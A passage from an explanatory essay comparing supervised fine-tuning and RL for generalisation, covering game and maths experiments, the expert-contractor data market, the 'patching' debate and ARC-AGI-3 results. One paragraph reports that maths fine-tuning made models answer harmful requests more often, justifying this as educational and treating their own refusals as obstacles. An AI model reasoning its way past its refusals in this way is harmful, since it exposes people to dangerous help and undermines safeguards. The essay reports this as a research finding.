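RL's advantage also depended on retries. In a separate set of runs on the text card game, training with one attempt per hand raised the score under the new rule by 0.48 points, and training with ten raised it by 5.99. The SFT copy had seen only single, correct answers, so it had no practice at revising. To check whether this explained its decline under the new rule, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on sequences that included mistakes and the program's replies to them. The model still got worse, and they concluded that the problem was SFT itself, not the data. But those sequences also came from the game in which face cards count as 10, so the experiment varied the answers but not the rule.

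### Varying the prompts and showing the working

Lin and colleagues first repeated the original result on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They then checked whether the model was still applying the old rule by telling it the new rule but marking its answers by the old one. Llama-3.1-8B, tuned on a single fixed prompt, solved 71% of card hands under the old rule and none when face cards counted as 5. When they told it the new value but marked by the old rule, it solved 68%. In Sokoban, the same method produced a model that ignored renamed commands completely and scored 90% when its answers were marked by the original commands.

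So the model had kept its skill but stopped using one part of the prompt. That part had never changed during training, so using it had never reduced the loss. The researchers therefore varied it. For Sokoban, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with random words in every example and stated what each word meant. For the cards, they trained on several different values for the jack, queen and king. They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning before the answer. The table shows the results for Llama on the card game.

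| Training | Old rule | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Fixed prompt, worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| Varied prompts, worked reasoning | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

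Lin and colleagues say that prompt diversity effectively resolves the failures that Chu's group reported. It does for Sokoban, where scores on renamed commands rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. But on the rule that Chu's group actually tested (the third column of scores in the table), prompt diversity without worked reasoning raised the score only from 0% to 6%.

The small size of the game may explain this. When a queen counts as 5, every hand still consists of numbers from 1 to 10, and the model has probably seen nearly all of those sets in training, so it only has to read the queen's value and recall a formula. It has no formula to recall when a queen counts as 12, which is outside that range. On this interpretation, varied prompts taught the model to use the rule, but short answers taught it little more than a table of solutions. The stored-answers reading fits that model fairly well.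 However, a model that has to write the formula at once also has no room to try out alternatives, so the result may reflect the lack of working in the answers more than SFT itself.

Worked reasoning made a much larger difference, but it came from another model rather than from people. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on each task with RL, sampled 16 solutions per problem and kept the correct ones. The best SFT results therefore come from imitating a model that had learned the task through RL. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. RL did better than SFT in one of the hardest conditions, Llama with five cards.

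### Longer training and better solutions

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* uses less artificial tests. Its researchers tuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and tested them on other subjects. As earlier critics had found, one pass through the data improved mathematics a great deal, while other abilities improved only slightly or declined. But when training continued to eight passes, scores on coding, science and instruction following recovered from an early dip and ended above those of the base model. A critic who stopped at the dip would have concluded that SFT does not transfer.

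Repeating examples helped more than one might expect if repetition mainly caused memorisation. With the number of training steps fixed, a model trained on eight passes through 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. Damage from overtraining appeared mainly in runs that combined 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

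They also compared different kinds of solution, and the table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The three mathematics datasets use the same problems. Countdown is an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target.

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Coding | Science | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
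| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, final solution only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, solutions by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The Countdown result is hard to explain by memorised answers, because the game contains no science questions or programs, and its solutions are useless for a mathematics competition. The researchers think the model learned general procedures from the solutions, such as checking a result and backtracking after a dead end. The model may already have been able to use these procedures, in which case the training elicited them.

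The effect depended on the model. Countdown raised InternLM2.5-20B's score on a standard mathematics test only from 53.7% to 54.5%. When the researchers trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the long mathematics solutions, the largest improved broadly, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved very little or got worse. The smaller models also kept writing long answers, which suggests that they had learned what reasoning looks like without learning to reason. Results from the same data can therefore suggest that a weak model learned a format and that a strong one learned a transferable skill.

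### Giving both methods the same number of solutions

In a typical comparison, SFT trains on one correct solution to each problem, while RL makes several attempts at each and learns from all of them. Hou and colleagues thought this was unfair to SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using eight attempts per problem, and then built increasingly large SFT datasets until the number of solutions matched the number of RL attempts. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks from other areas, including science, planning and Chinese-language questions.

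The base model averaged 33.8 on these benchmarks and the RL model 43.8. SFT on about 39,600 correct solutions, as many as RL had found, came close to the RL model's score. SFT on all 138,000 attempts, including the wrong ones, matched it if the solutions came from a suitable source.

| Source of the SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | As many attempts as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
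| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The evidence supports a draw between the best mixture and RL, although Hou and colleagues describe the mixture as better. The mixture scored 0.6 points higher, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, which does not include variation between training runs. With a second base model, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

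About 71% of the solutions in the largest dataset had wrong final answers, but adding them still improved the model. If SFT only stored answers, this dataset should have taught the model mostly mistakes. The researchers suggest that wrong solutions often contain correct steps, which the model could have learned from.

The researchers argue that more data helps because it covers more ways of solving a problem. They used a language model to sort the solutions by method, and found a few common methods and many rare ones. When they removed the rare methods from the training data, the tuned model used such methods in 40 correct answers on one benchmark, compared with 108 when the rare methods were included.

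They also prove a version of the idea for a very small artificial model in which each question has K correct methods. After SFT, this model succeeds on new questions if the method they need makes up at least 1/log K of the training data, but at most half the time if it makes up 1/K or less. With 1,000 methods, those limits are about 14% and 0.1%. RL rewards every correct method equally, so the model learns them all. But the proof assumes RL has the exact average reward, so it can't miss a rare method by chance, as real RL can.

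Answer format may account for a good part of the measured differences. One of the twelve benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score at least 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem only 1.1%. A score that far below chance probably means the model gave answers in a format the scoring software couldn't read. MMLU-Pro and a closely related benchmark account for about 70% of the gap between the RL model and this SFT model across all twelve, so it is hard to tell from the averages how much of the gap comes from better reasoning and how much from better formatting.

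The two studies' results on repetition conflict. With the same amount of computing, Hou and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a smaller set of solutions led to worse general reasoning than training once on a larger set. The difference may come from the data, though neither team tested this. Very long solutions from a larger model could take several passes to learn, while solutions from a model closely related to the one being trained might need only one.

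### Learning a new skill and keeping an old one

People who say that SFT memorises often merge three questions: whether SFT teaches a model anything new, whether the model keeps the abilities it already had, and whether a failure comes from the method or from the demonstrations.

The biggest failure in the original paper was a loss of existing ability. With commands it had not practised, the text navigator got 80.8% of its steps right before the extra SFT and 1.3% afterwards. Lin and colleagues saw the same loss happen during training, as their models mostly obeyed the new rules early on and then rapidly stopped. Earlier training had given the models an ability to follow stated rules, which the SFT evidently weakened.

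Lin and colleagues cite two other studies which found that SFT damages old abilities more than RL does. Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics helped models with other tasks, while SFT on mathematics often made them worse at tasks that needed no reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT caused more forgetting and changed models more from their original state. When Lin and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model, models trained with SFT followed changed rules better, but not as well as those trained on varied prompts.

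Even SFT that teaches a useful skill can weaken another. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, training on long mathematics solutions made all three tested models more likely to answer harmful requests. The tuned models often justified answering, for example by deciding that the information was for education. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training on long reasoning, 31.0% after training on the final solutions alone, and 6.3% before training. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles and treated its own refusal as one.

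Evidence that SFT fails to teach something new is harder to find, because the task must be one the model could not already do. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by changing the rules of arithmetic. A plus sign might mean multiplication, so that 123 + 10 equals 1,230, or every result might be 5 too high. The model has to work out the rule from examples. Tuning on such problems produced modest gains on the kinds of problem in the training data, but no meaningful improvement on most other kinds. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the models overfitted to the training patterns.

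This result supports the sceptics, but it concerns a harder skill than following an instruction. GPT-4o-mini solved 71.4% of the altered problems when the prompt explained the rule and gave no examples, but only 47.2% with 512 examples and no explanation. A contractor's demonstration normally includes the instruction, so the model doesn't have to guess it.

The same researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version adapted to mathematics. With 64 examples of a new rule in the prompt, the general model scored 34.7%. The mathematics model scored 20.4%, about what a model would score by ignoring the new rule and using ordinary arithmetic. Specialised training seems to have made the mathematics model less flexible. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT, because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

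### Whether the method is at fault

The replies to Chu's group show that the supervised fine-tuning loss doesn't force a model to memorise. When Lin and colleagues changed only the demonstrations, the model went from ignoring the rule to following it. An experiment that keeps the rule fixed throughout training can't show that the training method is responsible for what happens when the rule changes.

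The method still matters when the model would almost never write the answer on its own. SFT can teach an answer that the model would have written once in a million attempts. RL has little direct effect on an answer that rare, because it will almost never be among the model's attempts during training. RL mostly strengthens things the model already does sometimes, which is probably why it disturbs other abilities less. But along with the answer, SFT can teach accidental features of the demonstration, such as the value of a queen.

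This makes SFT more dependent on its data, and the best data in these studies came from RL. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from an RL-trained model, and Hou and colleagues got their strongest results mainly by training a model to imitate one. SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions gained 9.9 points over the base model, against only 2.9 with the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B. These results indicate that SFT can pass on what a model has learned through RL, but they don't show that SFT could have done as well with ordinary demonstrations.

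In one comparison in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the SFT demonstrations came from a larger model. With the same problems and number of training steps, SFT beat RL on all five reasoning benchmarks, while results for general abilities were mixed. The researchers caution that the two methods used different amounts of compute and that RL is sensitive to reward design.

### How far this applies to contractors' answers

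Almost all of these demonstrations came from programs or other models, and nearly all the training tasks have an answer that a program can check, such as a formula that equals 24. Much of what contractors write, such as a bedtime story, has no such answer. RL on stories needs a reward model like InstructGPT's, and these experiments did not test how well RL with such a model generalises compared with SFT.

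A typical contractor dataset, such as InstructGPT's demonstrations, has far more varied instructions than the card game, which had one rule. A model that ignored the instruction would have had a high loss on such data. The card game result is a better guide to narrow projects, in which a company pays for thousands of answers to one fixed prompt. If every request says to classify a complaint as urgent or not, the model may stop using the definition of "urgent" in the prompt and keep applying the old one after the company changes it.

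The findings about worked reasoning and the source of the solutions are less encouraging. People usually write down a finished solution and leave out the dead ends. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the human-written solutions were the only set that made Qwen3-14B worse on all four tests in the table above, and they cut its coding score by almost half. This does not mean human writing is bad training data, because these solutions came from a public collection, were often short, and sometimes skipped steps. A company can ask its contractors for complete solutions and check them. However, the machine-written final solutions to the same problems were also short, and they helped slightly.

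If solutions from a different model work less well than those from a closely related one, answers from people might work even less well, though Hou and colleagues did not test this. Matching RL with a large volume of human answers would also be expensive, since their largest dataset had eight attempts at each problem, including the wrong ones, and a company would have to pay people for every attempt. It is cheaper to have contractors write a problem and a way to check the answer, and let the model make the attempts. For this reason, some of the people who once wrote demonstrations now build tasks for RL.

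## Paid experts and the patching argument in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, many of the contractors who trained language models were doctors, lawyers, bankers or programmers. A growing share of their work was writing tasks, guides for scoring attempts at those tasks, and the contents of simulated workplaces where a model could practise, rather than writing answers. AI companies spent so much on this work that sceptics began to cite the spending as evidence that models generalise poorly, arguing that otherwise nobody would have to buy training for one skill after another. The spending is good evidence that models need far more practice than people do, but much weaker evidence that they only repeat what contractors taught them, because companies would also buy this training if it carried over only partly to other skills.

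### What specialists write instead of answers

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, describe a product of Surge AI, the data seller they work for. It simulates the support desk of an online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders and products, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each one, such as whether the reply points out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. A model attempts the task, another model checks its final reply against the list, and the reward for reinforcement learning is

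r = criteria met / criteria on the list

An attempt that meets eight out of ten criteria earns 0.8. Nobody has to write an example answer, so the model has no contractor's answer to memorise, although it could still memorise solutions it found itself.

Specialists write tests in much the same way. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark from the recruiting company Mercor, investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers worked on projects in teams, then wrote 480 tasks based on the project files. Experienced professionals estimated that a typical task would take them one to two hours.

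Supervised fine-tuning continues alongside this. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI, report that companies also collect a model's successful attempts and use them as demonstrations for fine-tuning. One founder told them that companies trailing the leaders prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

The sellers are mostly private, so the figures come from leaks, interviews and the companies themselves. Scale AI's revenue in 2024 was over $1.4 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, and Surge's was $1.2 billion, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and paid roughly two-thirds of the total to its contractors, according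 to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. That works out to about $2.3 million a day. In February, Business Insider reported that Mercor had over 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026).

In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has a network of more than five million experts. Given the February count, that number presumably includes many people who have signed up but do little or no work.

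A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the following year.

### Repaired prompts that break again

The idea that workers repair answers one at a time persisted after Smith's 2022 accusation. Mind Matters' *Verify, Then Trust* (2025) lists language model failures and attributes their disappearance to fixes by programmers and other workers.

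François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzle benchmarks, makes a more careful version of the claim. In the slides for his 2023 talk *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, he wrote that armies of contractors produce "pointwise fixes", so that a failing query starts working after a week or two but breaks again when someone changes the names or variables. In the *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he gives the example that, for a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the internet is full of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo. Chollet writes that developers later patched such prompts individually, that over 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and suggesting better answers, and that even the patched prompts fail after small changes.

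He presents this as an observation and gives no failure rate. A later model that gets the steel question right may have trained on a corrected answer, or it may be better at reading numbers. Telling which requires comparing results on questions someone had reported with results on equally hard questions nobody had reported, a comparison Smith's retests did not include.

Chollet also makes the stronger claim that any query that seems to work has an equivalent rewording that will break it. This could be true even of a very reliable model. If a model handles each rewording correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it fails at least one of 300 is about 95%. The failure rate is what matters to a user, and in the rewording tests by Sun's and Dong's groups it was much lower than one would expect from a collection of individual fixes.

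### The argument from spending

The newer argument doesn't depend on catching a patched prompt. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) starts from the companies that supply environments where AI models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. His reasoning has three premises.

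1. AI companies pay large sums for practice in particular skills.
2. A system that learned as well as a person would pick these skills up at work, with little practice.
3. The companies know their models best, and would not pay for practice that better learning was about to make unnecessary.

This implies that the companies expect their models to keep generalising poorly. Patel anticipates the reply that they only need to build automated AI researchers, which will then solve the problem of learning. He answers that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so a company with that plan would have no reason to pay to train its models in it.

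The best-known statement of the argument came a week earlier, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are an even more extreme version of the first.

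He added that companies may build practice environments that resemble well-known benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to, because they want good scores when they release a model. Together with weak generalisation, this could explain why models do well on tests yet can bring back one bug when fixing another.

Neither man says that models can only reuse stored answers. Patel's conclusion leads to that claim only if one also assumes that a system which generalises worse than a person does not generalise at all. Chollet's textbook comes closest to saying this, with its claim that a language model is "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data.

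### Other reasons to buy practice

Companies would buy training data for particular skills even if their models transferred a good deal from one skill to another, partly because it makes the models more reliable. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the job correctly about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. The model could do every step before the extra training, but many customers would pay only for the more reliable version.

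Buyers' requests fit this explanation. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want tasks a model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. By Li and Liu's criterion, practice on such tasks is elicitation. Some buyers also include tasks the model never solves at first, because these can become learnable later in training. That makes sense only if practice on the easier tasks carries over to the harder ones.

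Another interviewee said that the skills in a set of tasks should overlap and draw on common abilities. This overlap would matter only to a buyer who expected training on some tasks to improve performance on others.

Companies buy some information that no learner could work out alone. Foody distinguishes between knowing how people do a task and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. A brilliant accountant on her first day doesn't know which expenses her new employer won't reimburse. Foody is surely right that models can't deduce such knowledge, though he has a business interest in saying they lack it.

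Human professionals also train skill by skill. Surgeons learn one operation at a time, but people don't conclude from this that they only repeat memorized movements.

Patel's third premise is also doubtful. A company that expects much better learners in three years still needs something to sell until then, and it may not want to wait if a rival's model is good at spreadsheets. Sutskever's remark about benchmarks gives another reason for doubt. If a company buys practice to improve its launch scores, the purchase is not evidence of what it believes about generalisation. The purchases are also small compared with the companies' other costs. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing, more than most tasks cost to buy, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

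The spending is therefore consistent with two of the possibilities, that models don't transfer skills at all and that they transfer them partly. It is evidence only against the third, that they already learn like people. Patel was mainly arguing against that third possibility, and his argument against it is persuasive.

### Training on paid tasks and testing elsewhere

A direct test is to train a model on the kind of task that companies buy, then measure it on benchmarks that other people built. Surge has published two such studies. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* trained GLM 4.6, an open model, on 1,000 support-desk tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsing. The table shows each score before and after training.

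| Test | GLM 4.6, support-desk tasks | Qwen3.5-122B, office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the kind trained on | 25.4% → 36.8% | 10.0% → 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 18.8% → 25.6% | 22.2% → 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 68.7% → 76.1%, retail only | 54.8% → 60.1% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 91.0% → 95.5%, parallel calls | 55.7% → 59.2%, version 4 |
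| SWE-Bench Pro (changing real programs) | – | 20.5% → 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | – | 44.9% → 47.7% |

All of these scores rose. The last two rows are the most interesting because the office tasks included no software engineering. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test of its work rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. A habit of checking results, which is neither a stored answer nor a format, would be useful in both office work and programming.

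The improvements also show that the transfer was only partial. The second model gained 17.5 points on new office tasks and an average of 5.4 on the five outside benchmarks, though the scales differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. If coding tasks improve coding about as much as office tasks improved office work, a company that wants a model that programs better should still buy coding tasks, even though office tasks also bring some improvement.

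Surge sells such tasks, so it benefits from a finding that they teach general skills. Each study also reports only one training run, and neither compares these tasks with cheaper or simpler ones, so it's unclear whether expert writing caused the gains. In the second study, the model first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, which may account for some of the improvement. The reward also gave low-scoring attempts some credit for effort, such as using several tools. The researchers accept that part of the improvement may come from attempting and finishing more tasks. Toolathlon isn't a fully independent test, because the office tasks reused some of its tools.

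One result in the second paper supports the sceptics' view. Performance fell when the researchers trained the model for a second and third pass through the same 363 tasks, and they attribute the drop to overfitting. New tasks seem to have been more useful than further training on old ones, which gives companies another reason to keep buying them.

### How much practice each learner needs

The sceptics' best answer to the comparison with surgeons is that people also train for particular skills, but need far fewer examples. Sutskever gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt.

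In the Corecraft study, GLM 4.6 made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, or 16,000 in all. A person handling 20 support requests a day would need 800 working days, more than three years, to get through that many. The model still failed 63% of the new tasks afterwards, although missing even one criterion counted as a failure.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the model, since the teenager has been looking at roads and cars for years. Sutskever accepts that evolution and childhood may explain how quickly people learn to drive. But he points out that people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, which are skills too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Counting earlier experience doesn't remove the difference either, because a language model reads far more text in pretraining than any person could.

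Defenders can reply that a company trains a model once and then runs any number of copies, so 16,000 attempts may take little effort per copy. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks it fails for most jobs, which depend on details that differ between workplaces and from day to day. His example is a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell, given how her laboratory prepares its slides. An AI researcher told her that one could easily train a model to do this. Patel notes that she herself doesn't need a new training run for every such task.

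This is an advantage of human learners, but a learner can need many examples without memorising them. Sutskever's first student needed 100 times as much practice as the second and lacks skill outside contests, but still wins contests in which every problem is new.

### A test on unfamiliar games

Chollet designed his ARC benchmarks to measure how well a system handles situations that its developers could not have prepared it for. In 2023 he put the best language models at 5–10% on the first version, compared with over 80% for people. He wrote that researchers had to find out whether even that 5–10% came from crude reasoning, which might improve with scale, or from memorised patterns, which would require endless patching. By January 2025 he was saying, in a post quoted by Willison, that a system which passes the first version shows something "that isn't pure memorized skill".

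Systems have since passed it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. A new version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%. The best score for any leading model at the release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Models that had nearly perfect scores on the old puzzles therefore had almost no success on the new ones, as the sceptics would have predicted, although interactive games may be harder for a model as well as less familiar.

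Scores later rose. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, as the foundation reports in *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra's score is for the foundation's Standard harness, which uses the same software to connect every company's models to the games.

The test games are not public, so a model can't have looked up their solutions on the web. A score of 62.7% is therefore very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are helpless whenever a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data. But Astra may have learned how to approach games of this kind without becoming equally good at other unfamiliar tasks. By September the format was six months old, and developers could practise on the foundation's published samples and could have paid people to build more. Astra's score on the next new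 format, before anyone has trained for it, would better show whether its skill extends to unfamiliar tasks.

The rise also can't be credited to contractors. Opus 4.6 and Astra come from different companies and differ in their pretraining, reinforcement learning and probably the amount of computing they use to answer. The harness also affects the score. The same Astra model scored 37 points higher, at 99.9%, in a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view. Contractors may have built games for Astra's training, written tasks that taught it to explore and check its guesses, or contributed nothing relevant. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has not published its training data mixture.
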